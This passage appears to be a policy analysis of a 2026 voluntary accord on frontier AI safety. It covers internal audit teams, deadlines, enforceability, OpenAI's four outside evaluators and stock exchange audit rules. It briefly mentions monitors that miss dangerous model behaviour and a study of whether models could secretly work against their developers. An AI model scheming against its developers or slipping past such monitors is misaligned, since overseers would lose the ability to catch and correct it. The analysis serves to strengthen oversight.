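The accord describes the outside auditor, the outsider's assessments and the board committee as "independent", but not the internal team. This may be an oversight, because other parts of the text suggest that the drafters had something like internal audit in mind. The fourth layer distinguishes "internal and external auditors" from the teams operating the controls and gives the internal auditors a way to reach the board.

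Even so, a company could put the team under its head of research without breaking its promise. The committee would receive the team's reports, but the head of research would decide the team members' pay and promotions. The accord doesn't require the committee to approve the team's budget or the removal of the team's leader.

The team's task is also ambiguous. The team could "ensure" repairs by checking whether managers have fixed a problem, as auditors normally do. The accord does not specify whether the team may also design the repairs.

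The internal team and the outside auditor both have to determine whether the controls work "as intended". A company could meet this standard by setting a low target. A monitoring program meant to check one session in a hundred works as intended if it does so, even if most dangerous behaviour goes unseen. The EU Code sets a stricter test, which is whether the company's processes are adequate.

#### The deadlines

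The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met Trump's AI task force on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX was listed in place of xAI, which it owns. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

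The White House's statement describes the purpose as "to monitor model safety", which differs slightly from the accord, where the internal team checks whether the company's monitoring works. Safety teams ordinarily watch models for bad behaviour, and most of these developers already have people who do this. A company that reads the December wording generously could meet the deadline by renaming an existing team, which would leave nobody checking that team.

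The order of the deadlines is awkward too. Companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start without settled rules to audit against. They could use the time to criticise the draft standards, though it would be better for somebody else to judge the final version. The directors are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, when there will be little evidence of how the controls work in practice. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline requires the auditors to finish anything.

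#### What happens if a company breaks its promise?

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has no legal force of its own. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise the companies and creates no certification system. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

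A public promise to have an audit may be indirectly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that makes such a promise and never has the audit. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes this as making a voluntary accord somewhat enforceable. California's case against OpenAI uses a similar idea under state law.

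But a promise has to be definite before anyone can show that a company broke it. If a developer had formed no internal team by January, the commission would have a fairly simple case. If the developer had formed a team of three people who report to the head of research, the commission would have to argue that the developer had not really "empowered" them. That argument would be much easier if the drafters had written "an independent internal team that reports to the board committee".

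The Cato Institute also likes that companies can choose their own auditors and that these auditors don't need a government licence, because licensing can be slow and rigid. It may be right about licensing, but the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that letting companies choose their auditors has a drawback too.

#### Who has OpenAI chosen?

In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside organisations for the first stage of its assessments and linked their work to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four organisations are to have access to some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems.

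- **Apollo Research** will study whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, that focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI uses late in training.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training to help find and correct faults.

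METR's work on monitoring and Apollo's work on safeguards are closest to the outside auditing the accord calls for, because both test whether controls work. Transluce would examine the quality of OpenAI's tests, which is arguably more useful than checking that staff ran them. Goodfire's work looks more like technical help, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

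Goodfire may later have to judge a model it helped to improve. The EU Code defines an "independent external" party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The accord has no such definition. An evaluator that gets a large part of its income from OpenAI might therefore count as independent under the accord but not under the EU Code.

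None of the four is the internal team the accord requires. OpenAI could make that team more useful by having it follow up on the outsiders' findings. For example, if METR found that the monitors miss a certain kind of behaviour, the internal team could check every month whether the fix still works, long after METR's review has ended.

### Stock exchange rules

The New York Stock Exchange has required listed companies to have an internal audit function since the reforms that followed the collapse of Enron. The function must give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. A company may outsource it, but not to the firm that audits its accounts. The audit committee must meet the internal auditors separately from management. The exchange can publicly reprimand a company that breaks its rules and can ultimately remove its shares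 from trading.

Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it within months, after companies complained about the cost, especially for smaller ones. Most of the big listed AI developers trade on Nasdaq, including Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and now Anthropic. Many of them have internal auditors anyway, because internal auditors help a company meet the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirements on its accounts.

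OpenAI is preparing to list its shares. If it chose the New York Stock Exchange, it would normally have a year from the listing to set up an internal audit function. The exchange's rule covers risk management in general and doesn't mention AI safety, so the auditors could meet it without reviewing any safety test logs. For internal audit to cover safety, the audit committee would have to add the company's safety framework to the audit plan.
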